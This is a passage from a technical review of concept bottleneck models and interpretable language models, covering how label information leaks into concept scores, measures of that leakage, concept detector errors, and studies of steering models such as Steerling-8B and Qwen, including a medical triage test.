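| criticises the pasta | negative | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| praises the waiter | positive | 0.08 | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| criticises the waiter | negative | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

All eight scores are correct when rounded to 0 or 1, and each rounded pair adds up to 1 whatever the label. The unrounded pairs add up to more than 1 for positive reviews and less than 1 for negative ones. A linear last step with a weight of 50 on each score and a bias of −50 turns these unrounded sums into logits of 3 and −3, so it gives the right label a probability of 95% for each review.

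Joint training rewards this leakage. With the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, guessing the label gives a loss of 0.69 per review. The scores in the table reduce that to 0.05, while the concept loss, summed over both concepts, rises from 0 to only 0.10. Leaking therefore lowers the total loss as long as λ, the weight on the concept loss, is below about 6. A larger λ doesn't rule leakage out, because scores closer to 0 and 1, combined with larger weights in the last step, would carry the same information with an even lower concept loss.

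*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) shows the effect on toy data whose concepts give no information about the label. The classifier was still highly accurate with real-valued scores, but its accuracy fell to about 50%, the most these concepts can support, when the scores were rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding also discards uncertainty about a concept, which had improved accuracy on two other toy datasets. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random units switched off, recovered some of the lost accuracy without bringing the leakage back.

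*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found rounding concept scores weakens leakage but doesn't eliminate it. If the label influences how the network learns its concepts, the network can still move an uncertain score to whichever side of the rounding threshold helps the prediction. Independent training prevents this because the last step learns from the annotators' values instead of the network's scores.

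This mechanism requires only real-valued scores and a training loss that rewards correct labels, so it isn't limited to images. It applies directly to C3M and LICEM, which train text concepts and labels together. CB-LLM trains them in sequence, but its corrected training targets already contain the class label.

### Predicting the label from true and predicted concepts

One way to detect leakage is to check whether the predicted concepts reveal more about the label than the true ones do. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, order the k concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. They then train two linear classifiers to predict the label from the first ℓ concepts, one using the true values and the other using the model's scores. The gap at step ℓ is the second classifier's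 F1 minus the first's. The leakage score combines the gaps for every ℓ from 1 to k:

LEAK = (1 / kZ) Σ_ℓ max(gap_ℓ, 0)

Z is 1 minus the average F1 from the true values, which is the most that the predicted values could add. If the true values give an F1 of 0.6 at every step and the predicted ones give 0.8, LEAK is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The weakest concepts come first because they should predict little by themselves, so an accurate prediction from them is suspicious.

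Debole and colleagues applied this to image classifiers trained on concept labels from either humans or a vision-language model. One task was to predict the gender of celebrities from 39 other attributes, such as lipstick and neckties, and another used the bird photographs from Koh and colleagues' experiment. All classifiers for a given task used the same concept list.

| Source of concept labels | Faces: label F1 | Faces: concept AUC | Faces: LEAK | Birds: label F1 | Birds: concept AUC | Birds: LEAK |
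|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| LLaVA's yes-or-no answers | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| CLIP's similarity scores | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Grounding DINO's detections | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

On the face images, the classifiers with model-made labels predicted gender at least as well as the one with human labels, although their concepts were much worse. Several AUC values are below 0.5, the level of guessing, which is strange for a trained detector, so it's safer to compare the rows than to rely on the AUC values themselves. Human labels didn't prevent leakage, since the classifier that used them had a LEAK of 0.41.

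A low LEAK doesn't mean that the concepts are good. The bird classifier trained on CLIP's scores had the worst concepts in the table but almost no measured leakage. LEAK rises only when predicted concepts outperform true ones, and the true bird attributes almost determine the species, so predicted concepts have little room to do better.

Label quality depended heavily on the data. Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts descriptions in words, labelled the bird attributes with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90. On computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, its precision was only 0.18. Debole and colleagues suspect that such pictures are too unlike the detector's training data. GPT-4's labels for Text Bottleneck Models agreed with people's judgements far more often on restaurant reviews than on fake news. In both text and images, the final label can be accurate even when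 the concept labels are poor, so someone has to compare a sample of the concept labels with human judgement.

### Measuring leakage as information

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with information theory. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the label y, and the mutual information I(a; y) is how much of that uncertainty disappears once someone knows a. If c_i is the true value of concept i and ĉ_i is the model's score, the concepts-task leakage (CTL) is

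CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

In the restaurant table, knowing that a review is about the food removes none of the uncertainty about its label. But the score for "about the food" takes a different value in each of the four cases, so it fully determines the label, and CTL is 1, its maximum. Interconcept leakage (ICL), a companion measure, measures how much more information two scores give about each other than the true concepts do. It is zero in this example because each true concept already determines the other.

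Parisini and colleagues tested these measures on synthetic tables, simple rendered images, bird photographs and pictures of skin lesions. Two of their classifiers for rendered shapes had perfect accuracy on both the concepts and the label. When the researchers replaced all the concept scores with the true values, one classifier's label accuracy stayed perfect and the other's fell by 67 percentage points. The two models differed only in λ, at 0.1 and 0.01. Concept accuracy did not distinguish them, but CTL and ICL were clearly higher for the model that lost accuracy. Across eight versions of the datasets, the correlation between CTL and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, so CTL is a useful warning sign but cannot predict the loss precisely.

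They also used the measures to find what causes leakage. A small λ increases leakage, as the restaurant example suggests. Raising λ reduces it to a minimum above zero, but very large values can increase it again or prevent the model from learning the task. Unbounded logits leak more than scores between 0 and 1. Removing some concepts the task requires increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

When the true relationship between concepts and label wasn't linear, a linear last step also increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons. For example, slow service might take a star off a restaurant's rating only if the food is bad too. A linear layer subtracts the same amount for slow service whatever the food is like, so it can't reproduce these ratings exactly. Joint training can get closer to them by lowering the "slow service" score whenever the food is good. Most text classifiers with concept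 bottlenecks end in a linear layer so that people can see how much each concept contributes, but this choice may make the concept scores less reliable.

Concept embedding models represent each concept with a whole vector, which leaves even more room for extra information. Parisini and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which removing up to 90% of the bird attributes hardly changed such a model's accuracy. In their own tests, stronger concept training made each vector contain more information about its own concept but also about the others. LICEM uses the same kind of vectors for text, so the concern applies to it too, although these experiments don't show how much it leaks.

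Makonnen and colleagues define leakage for the whole bottleneck at once:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

This measure is the information that the predicted concepts ĉ provide about the label beyond what the true concepts c provide. Comparing the loss of a classifier trained on c with the loss of one trained on both c and ĉ gives an estimate. The measure can detect label information spread across several scores, which CTL may miss because it examines them one at a time. The measure can also detect a score that has lost some information about its own concept and gained the same amount from elsewhere.

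The measure was tested only on synthetic data with a controlled amount of leakage. The estimates generally followed the true amount but depended on the type of classifier, and some were negative, though the true amount cannot be. Anyone applying the measure to language models would first have to check that the two classifiers are good enough.

A model can score well on any such measure without using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.052 for an ordinary image bottleneck and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM's score is so low because its label prediction bypasses the concepts and works directly from the image. The comparison uses a single training run, but the explanation follows from ECBM's architecture.

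The measurements closest to text come from *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, which classifies news articles from their abstracts and photographs. Claude 4.5 Sonnet proposes the concepts, and the concept labels come from embedding similarity. A jointly trained bottleneck reached 98.1% accuracy, compared with 98.5% for the black-box model. The concepts it detected poorly leaked more than the others. The paper's own method, f-CBM, adds a version of CTL to the training loss. This added term squares the difference in information, so it penalises scores that reveal too little about the label as well as those that reveal too much. The paper reports much lower leakage with no loss of accuracy.

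However, the "true" concepts in that experiment are themselves similarity scores. CTL measures only the information the model adds to its labels, so it can't detect information already in them. CB-LLM's corrected scores could look almost free of leakage by this measure, because the class label is part of the targets.

### Random concepts and the number of effective concepts

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, prove how much information even a meaningless concept layer preserves. Suppose the hidden state h has d entries, the concept layer measures it along k random directions, and the last step is linear. For any linear classifier with weights w that reads the hidden state directly, the bottleneck can imitate its logit with an average squared error of at most

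v (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² when k < d, and 0 when k ≥ d

where v is the largest variance of the hidden state along any direction. With 768 entries in the hidden state, a common size for small language models, 476 random concepts would reduce this limit to 38% of its starting value. CB-LLM uses 476 concepts for DBpedia. It also retrains its backbone and removes negative scores, so the theorem doesn't describe it exactly. But the proof uses only linear algebra and applies to any frozen text encoder with a linear concept layer.

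*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* cites experiments in which classifiers built on random words were as accurate as those built on concepts chosen by people or language models, once the list had about half as many entries as the hidden state has dimensions. A classifier's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that its scores measure the named concepts, unless the number of concepts is small.

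Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing models at the same number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class in the last layer. If each class can use only five concepts, the last layer cannot combine hundreds of random scores to recover the hidden state. With this limit, their image classifier was 4 to 51 percentage points more accurate than earlier methods on five benchmarks. This difference may not appear when accuracy is measured without the limit.

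The limit suits tasks with many classes better than sentiment classification. With two classes and an NEC of 5, the last layer can use at most ten concepts, whereas CB-LLM has 208 for its film reviews. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* therefore proposes counting the concepts that contribute to each individual decision, so that different texts can use different concepts from a long list. Neither limit prevents joint training from hiding the label in the few remaining scores, and the restaurant classifier still leaks as much as possible with only two weights.

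### Scores that are wrong without leaking

A concept detector can fail even when no extra information leaks into its score. Schmalwasser and colleagues examined this in image bottlenecks added to a frozen backbone after training. They call a concept layer faithful if it detects the concepts as accurately as possible on the task's own data. This is narrower than the usual meaning of faithfulness because it doesn't cover how the classifier uses the scores.

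Concept detectors can fail when the data used to train them differs from the task data. A detector for "overpriced" trained on laptop reviews may rely on words about processors and screens, and so work badly on restaurant reviews. In their experiment with pictures of shapes, Schmalwasser and colleagues also trained concept detectors on visually different pictures. The detectors were 98% accurate on those pictures but only 77% accurate on the task pictures. The finished classifier was still 100% accurate, but replacing its last step with the correct rule from concepts to classes lowered its accuracy to 21%.

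A theorem about transferring classifiers between datasets limits the damage:

error on the task data ≤ error on the concept data + ½ × divergence + two further terms

The other terms account for the limited sample size and the possibility that no single detector works well on both datasets. To estimate the divergence, one trains another classifier to tell the two datasets apart from their hidden states. If its error rate is ε, the divergence is about 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the datasets are indistinguishable and 2 when the classifier is always right. The correlation between this estimate and the detectors' actual loss of accuracy was above 0.9 on the shapes and above 0.85 on bird photographs.

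This check needs no concept labels for the task and works on any hidden states, including those computed from text, but it assumes that the same input would get the same concept label in both datasets. "So cheap" may be praise for a lunch and criticism of a laptop, and the divergence can't account for this change in meaning.

The other cause of failure is a consistent mistake in model-made labels. Let δ_k(x) be the error in the label for concept k on input x, and h_j(x) an entry of the hidden state. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the detectors come out the same as with correct labels if the average of

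δ_k(x) × h_j(x)

over the task's data is zero for every concept and every entry. Random mistakes meet this condition because they cancel out over many examples. But if a model marks "slow service" whenever a diner sounds angry, the mistakes line up with whatever part of the hidden state represents anger, and the detector learns to respond to anger.

The experiment with shapes supports this. Detectors trained on correct labels with 25% flipped at random were still 98% accurate, while those trained on CLIP's labels were 56% accurate. Accuracy with the correct last step was 54%. The derivation requires a linear concept layer and a frozen backbone, but not images, so it also applies to text encoders with labels from a language model. It suggests that the number of wrong labels matters less than whether they follow a pattern. For instance, C3M's blending of examples should help the network resist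 scattered errors in ChatGPT's labels, but probably not consistent ones.

The average correlation between label errors and hidden-state entries is a poor way to choose between labelling models. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that this correlation was lowest for Grounding DINO, at 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP, and concluded that Grounding DINO is preferable by this criterion. Yet Grounding DINO's labels produced the worst result in the experiment, a classifier whose accuracy fell to 4% with the correct last step.

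These failures are separate from leakage. Detectors trained on correct labels for the task's own pictures made no mistakes, but the classifier still scored 0.56 on one measure of leakage. With the correct rule as the last step, that measure is zero by definition, even if the detectors are wrong half the time. Another measure, based on mutual information, showed almost no leakage in any of these models, so the amount is uncertain. The distinction doesn't depend on the measure. In the restaurant table, the decimals reveal the label even though every rounded score is correct. A detector that confuses "overpriced" with "expensive" is wrong even if the last step uses only its yes-or-no answer.

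### The case for leakage

Most researchers treat leakage as a fault to remove. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary whenever the concept list is incomplete, as it usually is. For example, a classifier with no concept for scales can't reliably recognise reptiles. The missing information is I(Y; X | C), what the input X still reveals about the label Y once the concepts C are known. A strict bottleneck discards this information and loses accuracy. Asking a language model for more concepts helps, but the resulting classifiers still tend to be less accurate than black-box models, and some specialised concepts are hard to put into words.

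The proposal is to allow "benign" leakage. Each concept's representation has a part C̄_i that an intervention changes and a residual R_i that it leaves alone. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold:

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), so the residuals contain everything about the label that the concepts miss.
- Localization: I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i), where −i means all the other concepts. What concept i contributes to the prediction is then found in the part that carries its name.

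For a restaurant with a popular terrace, the residuals would represent the terrace, and the part named "tasty food" would represent only the food.

To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds an intervention loss, the prediction loss with every concept set to its true value. The paper proves that minimising this loss achieves sufficiency, provided that interventions are localized and the last step is flexible enough. Localization rests on the hypothesis that neural networks tend to find simple solutions, and that using the concept where the intervention places it is simpler than storing a second copy elsewhere.

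The main experiment uses the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 attributes. A bottleneck trained to avoid leakage identified the species 47.6% of the time. A model with the same 22 concepts, 500 unnamed units and the intervention loss reached 73.3%, with almost the same concept AUC (93.7% compared with 93.9%). Of the five largest concept weights for each species, an average of 4.3 belonged to the same concepts in both models. Two training runs of the bottleneck without leakage had 4.5 in common, so the model with unnamed units seems to use the named concepts in much the same way. Without the intervention loss, the overlap was only 2.0.

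This is good evidence that extra information doesn't have to distort the named concepts. But the 500 unnamed units are a side channel, so the experiment mainly supports keeping the extra information outside the concept scores. It gives weaker support for scores like those in the restaurant table, where one number encodes both the label and the concept. Comparing only the five largest weights also leaves out the combined effect of hundreds of smaller ones. The 26 points of additional accuracy must come from information that the 22 concepts don't describe.

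Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage has drawbacks. It can make interventions ineffective in a badly trained model, and a user can no longer reconstruct the whole prediction from the concepts. The hidden information may also include shortcuts that fail on new data, though Espinosa Zarlenga regards this as a general problem of neural networks. On the second drawback, Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a leak-free model with an incomplete concept list can't fully explain its predictions either. That seems wrong for a strict bottleneck, because its concept scores completely determine its prediction. An incomplete list omits information needed to explain the correct answer, so the model is wrong more often.

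Parisini and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion for high-risk uses. They describe a model that recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, although the decision also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If information about the spread leaks into "tumour grade", a doctor who corrects the grade also changes that hidden information and may get a dangerous recommendation. Parisini and colleagues advise training several classifiers on the true concepts first. If even the flexible classifiers are inaccurate and no further concepts are available, the researchers would not use a concept-based model for the task.

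The argument from incomplete concepts is about information, so it applies fully to text. On Banking-77, nearly all of Self-LICEM's accuracy depends on information beyond the concept answers. Its chart displays this information under the concepts' names, so the leakage misleads readers. Steerling-8B also depends on information outside its named concepts, but it lists the contributions of its unknown concepts and its residual separately, so readers can see how much of a prediction comes from outside the named concepts.

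## Does changing a concept change the output as intended?

A concept's score can match its name even if changing the score doesn't reliably change the output as intended. Removing the ten concepts that contribute most to a classifier's prediction will almost certainly lower that prediction, and CB-LLM's units could set a text's topic only from lists of up to 14 topics. Steerling-8B has 33,732 named concepts that a user can turn up or down while the model writes. Guide Labs measured whether adjusting a concept brings the chosen subject into the text. An outside group tested whether such adjustments make the model's medical judgments more accurate, and got a much worse result.

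### Adding a concept vector to the hidden states

To steer Steerling-8B toward a known concept c, Madsen and colleagues scale its vector K_c to length one, which gives e_c. They then add a multiple of it to the hidden state at every position that still holds a mask, in every layer from a chosen one onward:

h ← h + γe_c

Most steering methods have to estimate a concept's direction from example texts. Steerling-8B already has one, because the model learned it during training.

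The same γ would affect some concepts more than others, since some concept vectors line up closely with the output vectors of particular words. Madsen and colleagues therefore set

γ = τ / max_y (e_c · W_y)

where τ is the largest direct rise that one addition can cause in any token's logit. In the earlier example of the concept module, "restaurant prices" had the vector (2, 1), so e_c is about (0.89, 0.45). Its dot product with the output vector for "bill", (1, 0.5), is 1.12. If no other word has a larger dot product and τ is 3, then γ is 2.68. One addition just before the concept module moves the hidden state from (3, 2) to (5.4, 3.2) and raises the logit of "bill" from 4 to 7. Additions at earlier layers also pass through the layers in between, which can strengthen or weaken them.

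The logit rises by 3 even if the score for "restaurant prices" stays the same, because the residual contains any part of the added vector that the concepts don't capture. Successful steering therefore shows that adding a concept's vector makes suitable words more likely, but not that the concept's score controls those words.

### How well topic steering works

Guide Labs has published two evaluations. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, used 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. The unsteered model continues one example prompt, "Things to know before you start", with advice on installing computer games. Madsen and colleagues used 72 randomly chosen concepts and generated 128 tokens from a fixed prompt. In both evaluations, a Mistral model scored how strongly the text expressed the concept and how well it read. In the second, a concept score of 1 means weak or indirect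 evidence of the concept, and 2 means the concept is clearly present. The harmonic mean of the concept and quality scores, 2/(1/concept + 1/quality), is low if either score is low.

| Evaluation | Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen, released model | none | 0.015 | 1.633 | 0.029 |
| Nguyen, released model | steering | 0.783 | 1.371 | 0.997 |
| Madsen and colleagues, after pretraining | none | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
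| Madsen and colleagues, after pretraining | concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Madsen and colleagues, after pretraining | steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Madsen and colleagues, after mid-training | steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering clearly introduces the intended subject, which almost never appears by chance, but it also makes the text worse. Nguyen's steered texts kept 84% of the unsteered quality score, and Nguyen concludes that steering adds the subject without seriously reducing quality. That is hard to judge without a comparison with prompting. Madsen and colleagues made that comparison and found that describing the concept in the prompt gave much better text than steering, with only a slightly lower concept score.

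The harmonic means also overstate how well the typical text scored, because they are calculated from averages across texts. If half the texts scored 2 for the concept and 0 for quality, and the other half the reverse, both averages would be 1 and so would their harmonic mean, even though every text scored 0 on one measure. Madsen and colleagues also calculated the harmonic mean for each text before averaging, which gave 0.963 for the mid-trained model instead of 1.148.

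After pretraining, about a third of the concepts never became active in the concept module, however strongly their vectors were injected. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the absence of injected vectors in training. They therefore added four short steering phases to mid-training, using about 400 million tokens with concept labels on individual tokens. They injected a concept's vector where its label applied. One loss trained the model to give that concept a high score, and a second trained it to predict words that are unusually common in texts about the concept.

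To isolate the effect of the steering phases, they repeated a 10-billion-token mid-training run with and without them. Adding the phases raised quality from 0.989 to 1.139, but the concept score rose only from 1.208 to 1.244, and benchmark results hardly changed. Most of the improvement in concept scores since pretraining therefore came from ordinary mid-training, while the steering phases mainly made steered text more readable. They don't report how well prompting works on the mid-trained model.

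Mistral is not a fully independent judge because it also named the concepts, but steering had a similar effect in an outside trial. In *Can You See What's Inside?*, Morishige (2026) asked the released model to continue a sentence about the most important thing when renting an apartment. Without steering, the model wrote about location and nearby schools. With the concept "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations" set to 2.0, it wrote about unpaid rent and eviction. At 3.0 or higher, it produced only repeated tokens, so the usable range is narrow.

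### Turning a concept down

Subtracting a concept's vector can have side effects. It lowers the logits of words that point in the same direction as the concept but raises those of words that point the other way. When Madsen and colleagues suppressed a concept about academic and commercial publishing like this, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They therefore combine a negative injection with a correction to the logits:

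ℓ_y ← ℓ_y − s × max(0, e_c · W_y)

where s is the strength of the suppression. The maximum leaves words with a negative dot product alone. They illustrate this method but don't report scores for it like those for adding a concept.

Nguyen's example of suppression uses an earlier method, which deletes a concept's contribution inside the concept module. The prompt is about a landlord who won't return a deposit, and the aim is to stop the model from mentioning tenancy law. The test is demanding because the prompt keeps steering the model toward that subject, but a single example can't show how often suppression succeeds.

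Only Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports a large effect. On prompts from WildGuard, a dataset that includes requests about weapons and self-harm, the share that produced harmful output fell from 80% to 29%. Guide Labs suppressed the concepts active in a harmful answer and also copied the concept scores of the sentence "I cannot help with that" into the model. The company says this worked better than fine-tuning a LLaMA-8B base model on 10,000 corrective examples.

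Copying a refusal is different from removing a harmful concept. A program that refused every prompt would produce no harmful output, so the test also needs harmless prompts, but Guide Labs gives no results for them. Unreadable text could also pass as harmless. The result supports using concept scores to trigger a refusal, but it doesn't show that the model can leave out a dangerous subject and still answer normally.

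### The medical triage test

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Steerling-8B a task with right and wrong answers. The model read 400 short patient cases and had to say whether each contained a hazard that needed action, such as a drug interaction or an overdose, and recommend what to do. Physicians judged that 144 of the cases contained such a hazard. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, and the other 200 were real messages from patients in Medicaid, a US public health insurance programme.

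For each case, Basu and colleagues chose 20 concepts and replaced their scores in the concept module with a fixed value at every token. They tried five values from 0 to 1, as well as values typical of cases where the model had detected the hazard. They also set randomly chosen concepts to 0 and 1 for comparison. On the physician-written cases, the unmodified model detected 47 hazards and missed 85.

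| Change to Steerling-8B | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
| Hazard concepts set to a high value from successful cases | 19 of 85 (22%) | 24 of 47 (51%) |
| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |

The difference in effect between changing the hazard concepts and changing random ones was not statistically significant (p = 0.84). Of the five fixed values tested, the best was 0, which switches the hazard concepts off, but even with that setting the model detected fewer hazards than before the intervention. Basu and colleagues conclude that the corrections come from disturbing the model in general.

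An even simpler possible explanation is that much of what the table counts as corrected and broken is ordinary variation between runs. The average concept score in the study was about 0.0001, so setting 20 random scores to zero is a tiny change. Yet 55 of the 132 answers changed, with 26 misses becoming detections and 29 detections becoming misses. Afterwards, the model detected 44 hazards, or one in three. If its new answers had been unrelated to the old ones, about 28 misses would have become detections and 31 detections would have become misses, which is close to what happened. The model chose its baseline words at random according to their probabilities, and Basu and colleagues mention switching this off only for two other methods. Running the unmodified model twice would have measured the variation between runs.

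The model also barely distinguished hazards from harmless cases, flagging 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases, so the interventions had little judgment to correct. The test is good evidence that these interventions didn't turn Steerling-8B into a competent triage assistant, but much weaker evidence that the concept scores have no effect on the text.

### Steering Qwen toward the right answer

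Basu and colleagues also tried other methods on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an ordinary language model that detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%). A probe they trained on its hidden states separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 98.2%. They call the difference of 53 percentage points between these figures a gap between knowledge and action.

Subtracting one percentage from the other isn't meaningful, because an AUC measures how well a classifier ranks cases, while a detection rate depends on the threshold for reporting a hazard. The probe may also rely partly on writing style. Of the hazards, 132 came from the physician-written cases and only 12 from the real messages, so a classifier that recognised only the source would have an AUC of about 83%. The probe reached 96% even at the earliest layer, which suggests that individual words reveal much of the answer. The hazard can be decoded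 from Qwen's hidden states, but that doesn't establish that Qwen recognised it and failed to report it.

The steering methods had mixed results:

| Change to Qwen | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Correction vector at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering vector at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
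| Random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Random vector, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |
| Steering vector at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Both vectors point from the average hidden state for missed hazards toward the average for detected ones. At strength 1, the steering vector did no better than a random direction. At strength 5, it produced a net gain of ten correct cases, while the random vector produced a net loss of six. The direction seems to matter when steering is strong enough, although there was no random comparison at strength 10.

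A vector that made Qwen recommend urgent care for everyone would also fix many misses and undo few correct detections. Basu and colleagues don't report how many of the 256 harmless cases the steered model flagged, so the 19 corrections could have come with many false alarms. They also calculated the vector from the same hazard cases they tested it on.

Basu and colleagues' sparse autoencoder intervention changed no answers, which is surprising. They found 3,695 features associated with hazards and set the top 20 to the average value from detected hazards, then to twice that value. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But their method also replaced the hidden state with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which would normally alter at least a few answers, so the software needs checking too. They trained the autoencoder on only 62,662 token positions, fewer than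 four for each of its 16,384 features. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines at steering, so this one failure is weak evidence against the method in general.

### Why the results differ

Guide Labs wanted a subject to appear in the output, so the same push toward that subject was right for every prompt. The other group's task, triage, requires the model to call for urgent action on some messages and reassure the senders of others. Turning up a concept such as "drug interactions" should produce more text about drug interactions whether or not the patient's medicines interact. Most of Steerling-8B's concepts are topics, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, and no topic corresponds to "this case needs urgent action".

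Basu and colleagues describe the concepts as medical, although the Atlas list is general. They chose the 20 concepts whose average scores differed most, in either direction, between detected and missed hazards, rather than choosing by name. With so many concepts and so few cases, some of these differences will be due to chance. The chosen concepts' average score was 0.053 for detected hazards and 0.051 for missed ones, so the scores gave little indication of what to change. A test of control through named concepts would pick those that a physician considers relevant before looking at the results.

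The interventions also act at different points. Guide Labs adds a vector before or during the later layers, which can then use it, while Basu and colleagues overwrite scores after the last layer. In the release post, Guide Labs cited the concept contribution of over 84% as a reason that editing concepts changes the model's behavior, but that figure includes unknown concepts, which the triage study did not edit. For one short sentence, Morishige found that the known concepts accounted for only 7% to 18% at each token. If that is typical, overwriting them affects a fairly small part of the computation.

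Basu and colleagues instead argue that the concepts contribute little because 99.92% of the scores were below 0.01. But such a high percentage is expected with a list this long. The remaining 0.08% is about 27 concepts per case, and the design uses at most 32 at each position.

The difference in method can't be the whole explanation, though. Morishige used the same function and software version as Basu and colleagues' triage study, and the intervention did change the topic. But Morishige set the concept to 2.0, while the triage study stopped at 1.0. The examples in Guide Labs' *Steerling*, the page for the software package, use 2.0 to amplify a concept and −1.0 to suppress it. Setting 20 concepts to 1.0 at once could still be a larger disturbance than setting one to 2.0, so it isn't clear that the triage study's intervention was too weak.

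Basu and colleagues also apparently tested the base model, which continues text and isn't trained to follow instructions. The package page offered no instruction-tuned version at the time. The lack of instruction training may explain why Steerling-8B did so poorly at triage before steering.

A program counted a hazard as detected if the answer contained a phrase such as "call 911", "urgent care" or "call your doctor". The prompt had the model advise a care coordinator, so a good answer might recommend contacting "the patient's healthcare provider", which isn't on the list. Twenty-one of the hazards concerned privacy, where a correct warning needn't mention medical care at all. With a better set of phrases, Qwen's detections rose from 65 to 105 of 144, and Steerling-8B's from 51 to 62.

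The program therefore probably misread about half of the 79 Qwen answers that it counted as missed hazards. Basu and colleagues argue that these errors don't bias the measured effect of steering, because the same program read the answers before and after steering. But they also used the program's decisions to calculate the steering vector. The vector may partly represent the difference between "call your doctor" and "contact the patient's provider". If so, some of the 19 corrections changed the wording of an answer that was already right.

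### Training a model to accept control signals

Both kinds of steering in Steerling-8B act on a model that spent nearly all of its training without them. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, gave their model Mancelle-3B a separate input for control signals from the start of pretraining. Their argument begins with how an ordinary model decides what kind of text it is writing. If f is the kind of text, such as an encyclopedia article or a forum post, then

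p(next token | context) = Σ_f p(next token | context, f) × p(f | context)

The model has to infer f from the context, so a few forum-style sentences can shift all of its later predictions. Supplying f directly removes the second factor, so the context no longer determines what kind of text comes next.

Mancelle-3B uses 844 control units instead of a single label. Castillo and colleagues built them by grouping 7,208 features of a sparse autoencoder, and each has a description in words. During training, they split documents into segments and identified which units are active in each. An encoder reads a selection of active and inactive units, and the text generator can use but not alter the encoder's output. Because the signal describes the segment the model is about to predict, it contains information that the earlier text lacks, and the model lowers its loss by relying on it. Castillo and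 colleagues also spliced unrelated documents together, which makes the earlier text even less useful for prediction. Without steering, the model predicts its own control signal for the next segment.

The test used 100 concepts kept out of training, each with ten ordinary instructions. GPT-5.6 Luna scored every reply from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. This is harder than free continuation because the model has to introduce the concept and still do what the user asked. Users can set the signal from example texts or a one-sentence description.

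The closest comparison at this size is Pythia-2.8B, which Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned on similar conversations. Steering Mancelle-3B had a stronger effect than prompting Pythia, applying either of two kinds of steering vector to it, or fine-tuning it separately for each concept. One kind of steering vector came close, but only at strengths that made the text incoherent. However, a version of Pythia that Castillo and colleagues trained to follow steering instructions in its prompt expressed the concepts more strongly than Mancelle-3B. Prompting Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B worked about as well as steering Mancelle-3B, and their replies were better overall, though both had far more training.

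A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of the design. Castillo and colleagues trained a 412-million-parameter version and an ordinary 399-million-parameter model with the same data and recipe. The version with the control input could be steered far more strongly, or more fluently at the same strength. This is good evidence that learning to use a control signal during pretraining improves steering. The control also held up better than prompting when an attacker added text designed to remove the concept, but not when the attacker could write directly into the model's internal states.

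The judge exactly matched human ratings only 60% of the time for concepts and 42% for fluency, so small differences between methods mean little. Mancelle-3B was also weaker in general ability, scoring 35.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 38.6% for the fine-tuned Pythia. Castillo and colleagues attribute the drop to repeating the same training data nearly ten times.

Mancelle-3B offers less explanation than Steerling-8B because its units don't add separate, known amounts to each logit. It does provide control over what a reply is about, and that control can persist when the prompt favors a different topic. Steerling-8B's results support a weaker version of this claim, and prompting is a strong alternative to changing its concepts. Neither model's results show that a user can correct a wrong judgment by changing a concept.

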